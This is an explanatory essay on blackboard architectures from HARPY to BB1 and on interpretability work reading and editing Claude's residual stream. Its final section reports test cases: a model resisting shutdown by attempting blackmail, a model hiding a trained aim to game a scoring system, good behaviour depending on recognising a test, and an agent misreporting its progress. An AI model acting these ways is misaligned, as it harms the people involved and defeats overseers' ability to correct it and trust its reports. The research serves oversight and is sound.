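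A larger test makes chance a less likely explanation for HARPY's lower error rate. Reddy reports that Hearsay-II made semantic errors in about 16% of some 100 sentences with the same grammar. These sentences came from the training data, which normally makes a system look better than it is. He also says Hearsay-II was 2 to 20 times slower than HARPY. By the chart's figures, it needed three times as much computation, and by the end of 1976 improvements had reduced this from 85 to 60 million instructions, or about twice HARPY's. HARPY was therefore probably more accurate and certainly needed less computation, but the familiar comparison of 5% with 9% is weak evidence of how much more accurate it was.

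### Why HARPY did better

Erman and colleagues say the exact reasons are difficult to determine, but offer three possible ones. The first is that HARPY could search more widely. Because most of the work was done in advance, each step took little computation, so HARPY could keep following a path through several badly matching segments. Hearsay-II had to give up on unpromising guesses sooner, so it was more likely to discard the right one.

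The architectures differed in how much work each guess required. Hearsay-II had to do work on the blackboard, which its designers had found slow, whereas HARPY needed only a score and a path for each active node. In earlier experiments with Hearsay-II, searches that began at the left of the sentence did badly, but HARPY always began at the left and did well because it kept many alternatives open until more of the sentence had arrived.

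The second reason is that HARPY had better juncture rules, while Hearsay-II had only a weak model of what happens between words. Erman and colleagues call this an accident of history, since nothing important about the blackboard design would have prevented Hearsay-II from using HARPY's rules.

HARPY had also been debugged and tuned much more than Hearsay-II, partly by chance and partly because of how the two systems were designed. HARPY's developers settled its structure earlier, whereas the Hearsay-II team replaced most of its knowledge sources shortly before the final test. But HARPY's tests also took fewer resources to run, so its developers could run more of them, and a team whose modules are easy to replace may be more likely to keep replacing them.

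Nobody appears to have measured how much each reason contributed to HARPY's lead. A first step would have been to give Hearsay-II the better juncture rules and repeat the test. Without such an experiment, the lead can't be attributed entirely to HARPY's use of one network instead of many modules.

### Richer knowledge and the later course of speech recognition

Erman and colleagues thought HARPY's structure excellent for a task with a simple, tightly restricted language. They expected trouble with tasks that need more complex kinds of knowledge, because everything in the network must be expressed as nodes and connections. Developers had added some knowledge, such as the expected length of each segment, but each new kind took ingenuity to include. The network and the time needed to compile it also grew quickly as the language became more complex.

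Reddy agreed that HARPY would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, but he thought better engineering could solve the problem of size. His group was already building Locust, a version that kept the network on disk and loaded parts of it as needed. With the 1,011-word vocabulary, Locust ran about as fast and as accurately on a minicomputer as HARPY did on one model of the PDP-10.

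Besides being limited by size, HARPY could return only sentences that its network contained, so a speaker who strayed from the grammar would at best get the nearest permitted sentence. Hearsay-II could fall back on fragments and try to interpret them. Reddy gives this as one of Hearsay-II's design goals, and also states the view that some kinds of knowledge are too different to share one representation.

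Speech recognition nevertheless became more integrated. A group at IBM, outside the DARPA programme, treated the task as a search for the most probable words given the sound. As KubeDojo recounts, the group's 1983 paper replaced hand-written rules with statistical models whose parameters were estimated from training data. Such models dominated the field for decades. Most leading recognisers are now neural networks that learn from many recordings and transcripts and produce text directly, with no hand-written grammar. The 1980 prediction concerned knowledge that people would have to write into the network themselves, and training removed most of that work.

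### Integrated but still readable

HARPY was about as integrated as a system could be, yet people could read what happened inside it. Being a single network therefore doesn't by itself explain why people cannot easily read today's recognisers. Each of HARPY's nodes carried a label for a sound, and a person could follow any path and read off the words. Someone who stopped it halfway through a recording could have listed every partial sentence still under consideration, with its score. It was also clear why HARPY dropped a path, because it did so when the path's score fell too far behind the best path's. In this respect HARPY was easier to follow than Hearsay-II, which kept its scheduling priorities off the blackboard.

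A learned network can still be readable. According to Lowerre's thesis, HARPY's developers used semi-automatic methods to learn pronunciations from training data. A person could check these pronunciations because they were sequences of labelled sounds. The templates that defined each sound were also learned from data, but they were harder to judge because they consisted of acoustic measurements. A reader could see which sound HARPY had matched to a segment, but would have needed to study the measurements to see why.

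The intermediate states of a modern neural network have no such labels, and splitting the network into modules would not by itself supply them. A modular system can also be opaque. Hearsay-II's knowledge sources were separate, but most had private state. Integration and unreadable representations can therefore occur separately, and an overseer who removes one may still have to deal with the other.

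The main drawback of integration was that it made HARPY harder to intervene in. The Hearsay-II team could switch off a knowledge source while the program was running. HARPY had no juncture module to switch off, because the compiler had spread the effects of the juncture rules across thousands of nodes. To change a rule, a developer had to edit the original and recompile the network, which was slow. But the original rules were still written in a form that people could understand and edit, whereas a network that learns its knowledge from recordings has no such source text.

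## HASP and BB1: recording conclusions and the reasons for each step

Hearsay-II's blackboard showed what the program had concluded, but its scheduler kept the priorities of waiting actions elsewhere. Two later systems recorded more. HASP, which interpreted underwater sound, kept a history of its inferences and used it to explain its conclusions to sonar analysts. BB1, a general-purpose tool, put its scheduling decisions on a second blackboard, so a person can find out why the program took a step by reading the same entries the scheduler used.

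### Finding ships by their sound

HASP had to detect, locate and classify every vessel in a region of ocean, using arrays of underwater microphones around its edge. Submarines mattered most and were the hardest to hear. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) compares the task to eavesdropping on an embassy party through microphones hidden near the bar, where everyone talks at once and the most interesting guests whisper.

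A ship's shafts and propellers give off steady tones. These tones appear as vertical lines on a sonogram, which plots sound energy by frequency and time. If only one ship is in range, a program can compare its lines with stored examples. When several ships are in range, their lines mix, and analysts have to sort the lines and identify the ships at the same time, because knowing a ship's type helps show which lines belong to it.

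The project began in 1972 at the request of Lawrence Roberts of ARPA, now DARPA. Researchers from Stanford and the company Systems Control Technology first tried to adapt DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules by systematically generating candidates and eliminating the bad ones. After a year they decided this method did not suit the problem and turned to Hearsay-II's blackboard. They finished HASP in 1975. HASP never processed real signals, since people picked out the line segments and described them for the program. Its successor SIAP, which ran from 1976 to 1980, automated that step.

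### The current best hypothesis

HASP's designers called the contents of its blackboard the current best hypothesis. The lowest level holds line segments. The levels above it hold lines, then sets of harmonically related lines, then sources (such as one propeller), then vessels. The top level is a "situation board" of all the ships the program has inferred are present, a format the analysts already used.

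Nii and colleagues print part of the hypothesis as it stood at 04:55 on the second day of a run. Vessel-1 has a position, speed, course and four possible classes: Cherry (8.4), Iris (6.9), Tulip (6.2) and Poppy (4.8). The numbers are weights, which are informal measures of confidence. Two sources support the vessel. A reader can follow the links down from the second, Source-5, and see that it depends on a single line, Line-25, which had appeared only at 04:55.

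The links also show where an entry came from. An upward link means that the program inferred the entry from data, and a downward link means that it predicted the entry from an earlier conclusion, such as predicting a set of tones from a ship's class. Each link also points indirectly to the knowledge source responsible. Nii and colleagues warn that working from expectations tends to confirm them, and recommend strong checks on such results.

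HASP's hypothesis gives less access to rejected ideas than Hearsay-II's blackboard did. It lists rival classes for a vessel, but the program keeps only one overall picture of which sounds belong to which ship. The hypothesis's history is also incomplete, because the program adds a time marker when a value changes but not when only its weight does. In one example, the markers for a source's type are two hours apart, and the weights may have changed any number of times in between. An analyst could see when the program dropped a possibility but not how its weight had declined before that.

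### Events, clocks and expectations

HASP organised its work around three lists. The event list held new data and recent changes to the hypothesis, the clock list held requests to do something at a set time, and the problem list held evidence that the program was waiting for. Data arrived in summaries of five minutes each, and every processing cycle went as follows:

1. The program adds the new data to the event list.
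2. It looks for requests on the clock list that are now due. In one example, the knowledge source RATIO-FINDER had asked to run again at 20:55 to check for a known ratio between the shaft and propeller of a Cherry-class ship.
3. It checks whether any event supplies evidence on the problem list. In the printed hypothesis, a report has placed a Rose-class vessel in the area. If a matching source turns up, the program calls the knowledge source that posted the expectation.
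4. It chooses a change to work on and calls the knowledge sources that can use it, with the more specialised ones, which the designers assumed to be more accurate, taking precedence.
5. These alter the hypothesis and add new events. The cycle ends when the event list is empty.

A strategy knowledge source sat above these routines and judged how good the hypothesis was and which task would improve it most. The program had no formal way to measure how far the hypothesis was from the right answer, so it relied on warning signs that an overseer could also have watched for. Repeated failure to find expected evidence suggested that the hypothesis was wrong, and a run of low-confidence guesses suggested that the analysis was "bogged down".

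### Explaining the hypothesis to analysts

HASP regularly printed an explanation of its hypothesis along with its open questions. Most expert systems of the time explained a conclusion by listing, in reverse order, the chain of rules that led to it. The HASP team found that this did not work for sonar analysts. The program worked on all the vessels in parallel, but the analysts wanted the full case for one vessel before moving on to the next. They also wanted only the important steps.

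The team therefore added another knowledge source, which searched the history of events, selected the important ones and put them in an order that the analysts accepted. In the summary printed with the Vessel-1 hypothesis, a new line segment matched no earlier line, so the program created Line-25, a new harmonic set and Source-5. Source-1 and Source-5 have a known ratio, which supports assigning both to Vessel-1, and this raises the weight of the Cherry class. The summary ends with a pending problem. A Cherry-class ship should show a "dependency" of 5 in the propeller and 6 in the shaft, but the program has not yet observed the 5. An analyst can see from this what further evidence would strengthen the conclusion.

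The account is easier to follow than the raw history because it leaves things out and changes the order. Its first statement combines several events that were far apart in the processing. An analyst could use it to check the case for a vessel, but not to learn what the program had worked on first. The summary also gives a weight of 4.0 to the idea that Source-1 is a Cherry propeller, while the hypothesis printout gives 5.5. The 4.0 may be an intermediate value, but the summary does not label it as one.

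### How well HASP did

MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, tested SIAP between December 1976 and March 1978 at DARPA's Acoustic Research Center, comparing its results with those of two expert sonar analysts. The first experiment tested detection and classification on data derived from real ocean events. MITRE concluded that, for this "restricted ocean scene", the program's results were comparable to an expert's. In the second experiment, the program had to combine information from several arrays. Its interpretation of the scene was as good as one analyst's and more thorough than the other's.

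The third experiment added automatic measurement of the signals. The program's description of the scene was again very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more contacts. A later experiment showed that the extra contacts came from the signal-processing software the sponsor had required, which broke some broad lines into several narrow ones. The program then treated these as separate sounds. The team largely solved the problem by adding rules for grouping lines.

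These results are encouraging, but two analysts are a small comparison group, and the conclusions that Nii and colleagues quote are judgements in words, without error rates. The experiments also evaluated only the program's picture of the ocean. They did not measure the value of its explanations or test whether analysts who read the summaries caught more of the program's mistakes.

### BB1's second blackboard

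HASP could explain its conclusions about ships, while BB1 let users ask a program why it had chosen one action over another. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford proposed BB1's design in 1985, and *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) illustrates it with a worked example.

A BB1 program has a domain blackboard for the problem and a control blackboard for a plan of the program's own work. Domain knowledge sources write on the first and control knowledge sources on the second. Their activations all wait on one agenda, and a single scheduler repeats three steps:

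1. Run the chosen action, which changes one of the blackboards.
2. Add newly triggered activations to the agenda, and rate everything on it against the current plan.
3. Choose the activation with the highest rating among those that can run.

An action that changes the plan can therefore change the ratings in the very next step.

The case comes from PROTEAN, a BB1 program that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from biochemical constraints. Its control blackboard has three levels. A strategy entry describes a large part of the work, such as "incrementally assemble one partial arrangement". A focus entry describes a kind of action to prefer temporarily. The heuristic level holds the rules for combining ratings and choosing an action, and a general preference for control actions.

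PROTEAN builds up a partial arrangement of the protein's pieces, such as its helices. It fixes one piece, called the anchor, and anchors another piece by working out where it could lie relative to the first. It can then yoke two pieces, which means using the constraints between them to narrow down where both could be.

The program rates an action by comparing it with a focus, term by term. Suppose the focus is to position pieces in the first arrangement using strong constraints, and the waiting action would anchor a particular coil. Anchoring is a form of positioning, and the coil is the right kind of piece in the right arrangement. The constraints are only moderately strong, so the match is good but incomplete.

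### From a strategy to an action

In the published run, PROTEAN works on part of a protein called the lac repressor. On cycle 0, a control knowledge source posts the main strategy, S1, and a focus, F1, that favours control actions. S1 prescribes several sub-strategies in order. A general-purpose control knowledge source marks the first sub-strategy as current, and this change triggers a second knowledge source, which posts that sub-strategy as S2. The same process then turns the first item of S2 into a focus, F2, on creating an arrangement.

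On cycle 5, the scheduler uses F2 to choose the first action on the protein itself, which creates the arrangement. Another control knowledge source then deactivates F2 because its objective has been met, and S2 moves on to its next item, which is to add pieces to the arrangement. This item becomes F3 on cycle 8, and for several cycles starting with cycle 9, the scheduler uses F3 to choose which pieces to add.

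By cycle 27, two planned foci are active. F5 favours anchoring long, inflexible pieces to Helix 1, and F6 favours yoking such pieces together. The highest-rated activation, at 196, would yoke Helix 2 with Helix 3, but it cannot run because Helix 3 has no anchored position yet. The scheduler instead chooses an activation rated 92, which would anchor Helix 2.

Two control knowledge sources respond. Anchoring Helix 2 has left too many possible positions, so one source posts F7, which favours reducing them by sampling. The other, Enable-Priority-Action, reacts to the blocked yoking action by posting F8, which favours anything that would get Helix 3 anchored. Johnson and Hayes-Roth had also designed a knowledge source for when no available action suits an important focus, but had not yet implemented it.

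| Cycle | What PROTEAN does | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Anchors Helix 2 to Helix 1 | Highest-rated action that can run (92) |
| 28–29 | Posts F7 and F8 | F1 favours control actions |
| 30 | Anchors Helix 3 to Helix 1 | Highest rating under five foci, including F8 |
| 31 | Deactivates F8 | Helix 3 now has an anchored position |
| 32 | Reduces the positions of Helix 2 | Highest rating under four foci, including F7 |
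| 33 | Deactivates F7 | The positions are now fewer |
| 34 | Yokes Helix 2 with Helix 3 | High rating under F5 and F6 |

Johnson and Hayes-Roth give the totals of 92 and 196 but not how much each focus contributed, so the following figures for cycle 30 are invented. They assume that each focus gives an action 0 to 100 points and that the scheduler adds these up. F1 and F6 are left out because neither action is a control action or a yoking action.

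| Waiting action | F5: anchor pieces | F7: reduce Helix 2's positions | F8: get Helix 3 anchored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Helix 3 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| Reduce Helix 2's positions | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Anchoring Helix 3 scores 180 and reducing Helix 2's positions scores 100, so the program anchors Helix 3 first. Without F8, anchoring Helix 3 would score 80, and the program would reduce Helix 2's positions first.

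### Answering "why this step?"

Johnson and Hayes-Roth report that BB1 systems could explain their own actions and that this ability depended critically on the control blackboard. They do not include a sample explanation, but the entries in the PROTEAN run contain enough information to construct one.

PROTEAN anchored Helix 3 on cycle 30 because F8 favoured actions that would give Helix 3 an anchored position. The program had posted F8 because yoking Helix 2 with Helix 3 had a high rating, 196, but could not run without that position. The rating was high because of F6, part of the plan for the second sub-strategy, S3, which was to position the pieces that could be anchored.

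Each answer refers to an entry or a rating that existed before the step it explains. The chain of reasons still stops at some point. The entries in the run show that the program prefers to yoke long, inflexible pieces, but they do not show why the people who wrote the strategy thought this was a good way to model a protein.

Some of the wording in a focus also needs interpretation. A person who reads "strong constraints" may not know how strong a constraint must be to count. To predict the ratings, an overseer would have to know how the program applies such terms.

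### Editing the plan

An overseer who could write on the control blackboard could redirect PROTEAN without changing its knowledge of proteins. The effect would depend on which level of the blackboard the overseer edited.

Deleting a focus would take effect fastest, because the scheduler rates the whole agenda again on every cycle, but a control knowledge source might restore the focus. Enable-Priority-Action runs whenever a highly rated action has an unmet precondition, so if the overseer deleted F8 and left F6 alone, the program could well post F8 again. Weakening F6 would be more reliable, because the yoking action would then lose the high rating that led to F8.

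Editing a strategy entry would change more of the program's work, but the change would take effect later. If the overseer removed a step from a strategy's list, the program would never post the foci for that step. Foci already on the blackboard would stay active until the program met their objectives, so the overseer would also have to deactivate them to change course at once. A newly added step would have no effect unless some control knowledge source could turn it into foci.

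A focus only affects how actions rank, so none of these edits would forbid an action. The scheduler takes the best action available, so one that the overseer has pushed to the bottom of the agenda may still run when nothing better is left. To prevent that, the overseer would have to remove the activation from the agenda or disable the knowledge source that produces it.

### The cost of planning, and who schedules the scheduler

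Much of a BB1 program's activity is planning its own work. In the PROTEAN run, eight of the first nine cycles changed only the plan, as did four of the six cycles from 28 to 33. Cycles are a rough measure, since working out the possible positions of a helix probably takes much more computation than posting a focus. Planning can also save work by steering the program away from unhelpful actions.

Johnson and Hayes-Roth say that the value of a control architecture depends on what it can do, whether applications benefit from this, and how much overhead it adds. Their article addresses the first two and refers to a separate study by Alan Garvey and others for the third, saying that current evidence suggests the computational advantages outweigh the overhead. The panel on control at the 1987 Seattle workshop took a similar view, citing Hayes-Roth's 1985 work, but also raised the overhead of control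 in real-time systems as an issue. The favourable evidence thus came largely from BB1's own developers. Overhead is a more serious problem for a program like Guardian, a later BB1 application that monitored patients in intensive care, because a patient's condition can change while the program is still planning.

Using knowledge sources for control also risks an infinite regress. If a program relies on control knowledge sources for the knowledge to choose its next action, something has to choose among those sources. Another blackboard for that choice would also need a scheduler.

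HASP avoided the regress with a fixed hierarchy, in which the strategy knowledge source was at the top and nothing chose among strategies. BB1 puts control actions on the same agenda as all other actions, and one scheduler chooses among them. The regress ends in the three-step cycle, which is ordinary program code and needs no plan of its own. An overseer has to trust that small, fixed cycle or read its code, but can inspect the plan the cycle applies.

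PROTEAN's way of ranking control actions makes the first objection harder to answer. F1 ranks them above all other actions, so on cycles 28 and 29 the program extended its plan without considering whether the time would be better spent on the protein. F1 is itself an entry, and a designer could replace it with a more selective rule, but the program would then have to spend some effort estimating the value of each piece of planning.

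Johnson and Hayes-Roth claim that, despite these drawbacks, BB1 has the advantage of generality. Hearsay-II combined similar methods of choosing actions, but its designers built each one specifically for speech. BB1 supplied them in a form that other applications could reuse. Johnson and Hayes-Roth had also tried the approach in FEATURE, a program that identified interesting features of protein structures.

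### Stored reasons and later justifications

F8 is a stored reason that influenced a choice. The program posted it by cycle 29, and the scheduler used it to calculate the ratings on cycle 30. A justification written afterwards can be accurate, but the choice did not depend on it. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the wording alone, because the sentence "PROTEAN anchored Helix 3 so that it could yoke it with Helix 2" could summarise F8, or a program could have composed it later because it sounded plausible.

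An early date does not show that the entry affected the choice either, since the scheduler may have ignored it. To test this, an overseer can restore the program to its earlier state, remove the entry and run the scheduler again. Even if the choice stays the same, the entry may have contributed. In the invented example, if F7 had not existed, anchoring Helix 3 would have won with or without F8, although F8 supplied more than half of its points. The overseer should therefore compare the ratings as well as the final choice, which requires a record of how much each focus contributed.

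HASP wrote its summaries afterwards from a record of the inferences it had actually made. The analysis did not use the summaries, so a mistake in selecting or ordering events could have misled an analyst without changing the program's conclusions about the ocean. An analyst who doubted a summary could look up the data and rules behind the hypothesis. When a language model explains a choice it has already made, its overseer may have no comparable record to check.

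BB1 also had to assemble its explanations after the event, from entries it had recorded earlier. A program that turns entries F6 and F8 into a sentence can omit one or overstate its importance. An overseer who relies on the sentence should check it against the control blackboard as it stood when the scheduler made the choice.

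## Shared stores inside a single neural network

BB1's plan was readable because its programmers had decided what a focus was and which terms it could contain. The parts of a neural network can also share a store, but it holds long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Some designers build in a small store and make the parts compete to write to it. Ordinary transformers have a much larger one, the residual stream. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that they could read a small part of this stream as words in Anthropic's Claude models and change the models' answers by editing that part.

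### Global workspace theory

The small built-in store follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of consciousness, which describes the brain as many specialised processes that run in parallel, outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processes. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines the workspace as a common space of fixed capacity in which the brain's modules share information. This is the layout of a blackboard system, and Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, note that the shared representation is sometimes called a "blackboard". But Baars's workspace has much less space than Hearsay-II's blackboard. Processes compete for a few places, and whatever gets in reaches all of them, not only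 those that look for it.

### A built-in workspace with a few slots

Goyal and colleagues started with networks already divided into modules. In some of these networks, each module is a small network with its own state. In a transformer, they treat each input position as a module. Such modules normally exchange information in pairs. The new design instead gives them a shared workspace M, a table with a few rows called slots. At each stage of computation, the modules write to the slots and then read from them.

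For the writing step, let R be a table that holds the current state of each module in one row. The slots change as follows:

M ← softmax[(M Wq)(R We)ᵀ / √d] (R Wv)

Each W is a table of learned weights. Each slot's contents produce a query, and each module's state produces a key and a value. Queries and keys are lists of d numbers, and multiplying them together gives every module a score for every slot. The softmax function turns a slot's scores into shares that add up to 1, and the slot takes in the modules' values in those proportions.

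Goyal and colleagues' example is a car in which an alarm should override routine driving. Suppose that a module which has detected a loud thud scores 2 for some slot, the lane-keeping module scores 1 and the radio module scores 0 (these numbers are invented). Softmax gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the slot. In a stricter variant, only a fixed number of top-scoring modules may write, which could shut out the radio altogether. A gate then mixes the result with what the slot held before:

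new slots = I × tanh(M) + F × old slots

I and F are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the modules' inputs and the old slots. They let a slot keep its contents over many stages.

In the reading step, module k turns its state hₖ into a query and compares it with a key from each slot. This gives a share sₖⱼ for each slot j. The module adds the slots' values vⱼ to its own state in those proportions:

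hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ vⱼ

The competition does part of a scheduler's job by determining which modules' contributions count. BB1's scheduler rated actions against a focus that a person could look up, whereas the scores in this competition come from learned weights. The workspace also saves computation, because the amount needed grows linearly with the number of modules instead of quadratically, as it does in pairwise exchange.

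The size of the workspace mattered a lot in a test where the network predicted the paths of bouncing balls. The separation score below measures how well the network's internal representation distinguishes the balls, where 1 is perfect.

| Slots in the workspace | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
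| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the decline at ten slots as support for limiting the workspace. But two slots did worse than no workspace at all, so a designer has to find the right size by trial.

Results on other tasks were more modest. In one, the network had to identify which of 36 cells held a target object at the end of a video. Transformers with a workspace got 71.1% or 71.3% right, depending on the form of competition, and the ordinary transformer got 70.8%. The uncertainty on the ordinary transformer's score is 0.44 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. On 36 pairs of Atari games, where a network learned one game and then another, the workspace raised median performance by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second.

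The workspace helped an observer most clearly in a network that drew rows of four handwritten digits pixel by pixel. Without the workspace, one module was active for every pixel, but with it, one module handled the digits, another the gaps between them and a third the area above and below, so a person could see which module worked on which part of the image. Goyal and colleagues did not decode the contents of the slots, so they did not show that the workspace was readable. They also did not edit a slot to see what would change. In a separate test, they erased the whole workspace at every layer, and the network learned much more slowly. This suggests that the stored contents matter, but it does not show what they mean.

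### The residual stream as a running sum

Ordinary transformers have no separate table of slots. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now standard description of their shared store. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. If the network has n layers, the vector at the end is a sum:

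final vector = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e represents the token itself. The attention heads of layer i add aᵢ, and that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that works on one position at a time, adds mᵢ. Each block calculates its contribution from the sum so far, and the network predicts the next token from the final vector.

Attention heads move information between positions. Suppose a head is working at position t, and x(s) is the residual stream at an earlier position s. The head derives a query from x(t) and a key from each x(s), and the match between them determines a weight A(t, s). It then adds this to the stream at t:

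head output = Σₛ A(t, s) W_O W_V x(s)

The table W_V selects what the head reads from position s, and W_O determines the direction in which the head writes it at position t. For example, in a story about a woman called Marie, a head working on the word "she" might give most weight to the position of "Marie" and copy information about her.

Blocks can only add to the residual stream, not overwrite it, but a later block can cancel earlier information by adding its negative. The sum doesn't show which block added what. If two blocks add 3 and 4 to a value that starts at 0, later blocks receive only 7.

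The individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Suppose a stream of two numbers represents "plural" as (1, 0) and "past tense" as (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the network's weights are rotated to match, the network produces exactly the same text, but neither number now stands for one concept. Nothing in training favors the arrangement that is easier for a person to read.

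Concepts can also overlap. A stream of two numbers fits only two directions at right angles, but a network could store three concepts in it at angles of 120 degrees. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, a block that reads the second will get −0.5 instead of 0. The network can tolerate this interference if few concepts are present at once. Many researchers think that language models represent far more concepts than their streams have numbers, an idea called superposition.

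Even so, layers learn to pass information through particular parts of the stream. *Talking Heads* describes two language models in which earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. One of these subspaces in GPT-2 has three dimensions. The subspaces are a little like the levels of a blackboard, except that researchers have to find them after training.

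### Finding directions that correspond to words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that dispose a model to say particular words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, takes three steps for each layer:

1. Calculate how much a slight change to each number in the stream would change each number in the final vector, at the same position and at later ones. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian.
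2. Average the tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, which gives a single table J.
3. Multiply J by W_U, the table that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token.

Each row of W_U J is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one token, and Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. To read a state h, they calculate softmax(W_U norm(J h)), where norm rescales the vector, and list the highest-scoring tokens. The averaging in step 2 is meant to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses that word in one passage.

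The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so combining enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. The J-space part of a state is the nearest state in the J-space, and the difference between the two is the part outside it.

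They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described depth in the network on a scale from 0 to 100. Before about 38, the lens mostly returns noise. Between 38 and 92 it often lists words related to the task, and after 92 it mainly lists the next output token. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 about eight points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appeared in the model's answer.

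### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether such words affect the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two of them. Suppose a state contains 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector (again invented numbers). The swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything else in the stream unchanged. The model normally continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it continued with 6.

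On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the swap put the expected new answer first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" vector might have contained some of the answer 8, so the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and used it to find the number.

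One swap could also change the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present, so an overseer could not rely on an edit working just because the right word is in the vocabulary.

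Two further tests compared the J-space with the rest of the stream. In the first, the model had to choose and name a member of a category, such as a sport. In the second, it answered two-step questions like the one about spiders. The researchers derived representations of the concepts by other means, split each into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| What they swapped | Named item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer first |
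|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | No effect | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of a typical concept's variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step test, but it produced most of the effect. The last row indicates that the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

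The model can also put a concept there on request. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list across a range of layers. Telling the model to ignore a concept worked imperfectly, because the instruction made the concept appear more often than when it was not mentioned.

### What lies outside the J-space

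Most of the stream lies outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions would explain. The directions outside it largely carry information about syntax and bookkeeping, but for some tasks the model also uses information there that it can describe if asked.

Line length is one example. When the model continued text with regular line breaks, it broke lines at about the right width. No numbers appeared in the readouts, and an edit that replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, numbers did appear, and the same edit changed its answer from 46 to 65. Across eleven passages, the model used the line length in both cases but put it in the J-space only when it had to state the number or reason with it.

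A word in the readout may also have no influence on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language, for instance from Spanish to French. The model then named the wrong language, and when asked for an author who wrote in the language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts about as often for this task as for the others. However, the edit covered only the tokens of the question, so the model may still have picked up the language from the unedited passage.

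The broadest test removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text, but it fell well below that of Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps in a chain of thought.

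Anthropic's own summary divides tasks too neatly into those that involve the J-space and those that don't. It says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" in such experiments, and it lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. But Claude's performance on trivia questions also dropped sharply, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

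The same kind of removal made Claude's accounts of its own experience more mechanical, but it did the same to Claude's descriptions of other people's feelings. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the J-space is a special source of knowledge about the model itself.

### Unspoken assessments

An overseer would most like to find assessments that affect the model's behaviour but don't appear in its text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for them in a test where Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

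The team then removed about thirty vectors for words that indicate a test, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model's output described the situation as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none without the edit. Some of the model's good behaviour had therefore depended on recognising the test, though it still declined in 93% of the edited runs, usually on ethical grounds.

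The lens also exposed an aim that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, which was to favour answers that it expected a flawed scoring system to reward. The model hid this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts at the start of its answers, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in those of a comparison model. The investigators knew which words to look for, which made the task easier than searching for an unknown aim.

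Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change the J-space through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In cases where an agent had faked a software bug, the average dishonesty score for its progress report fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

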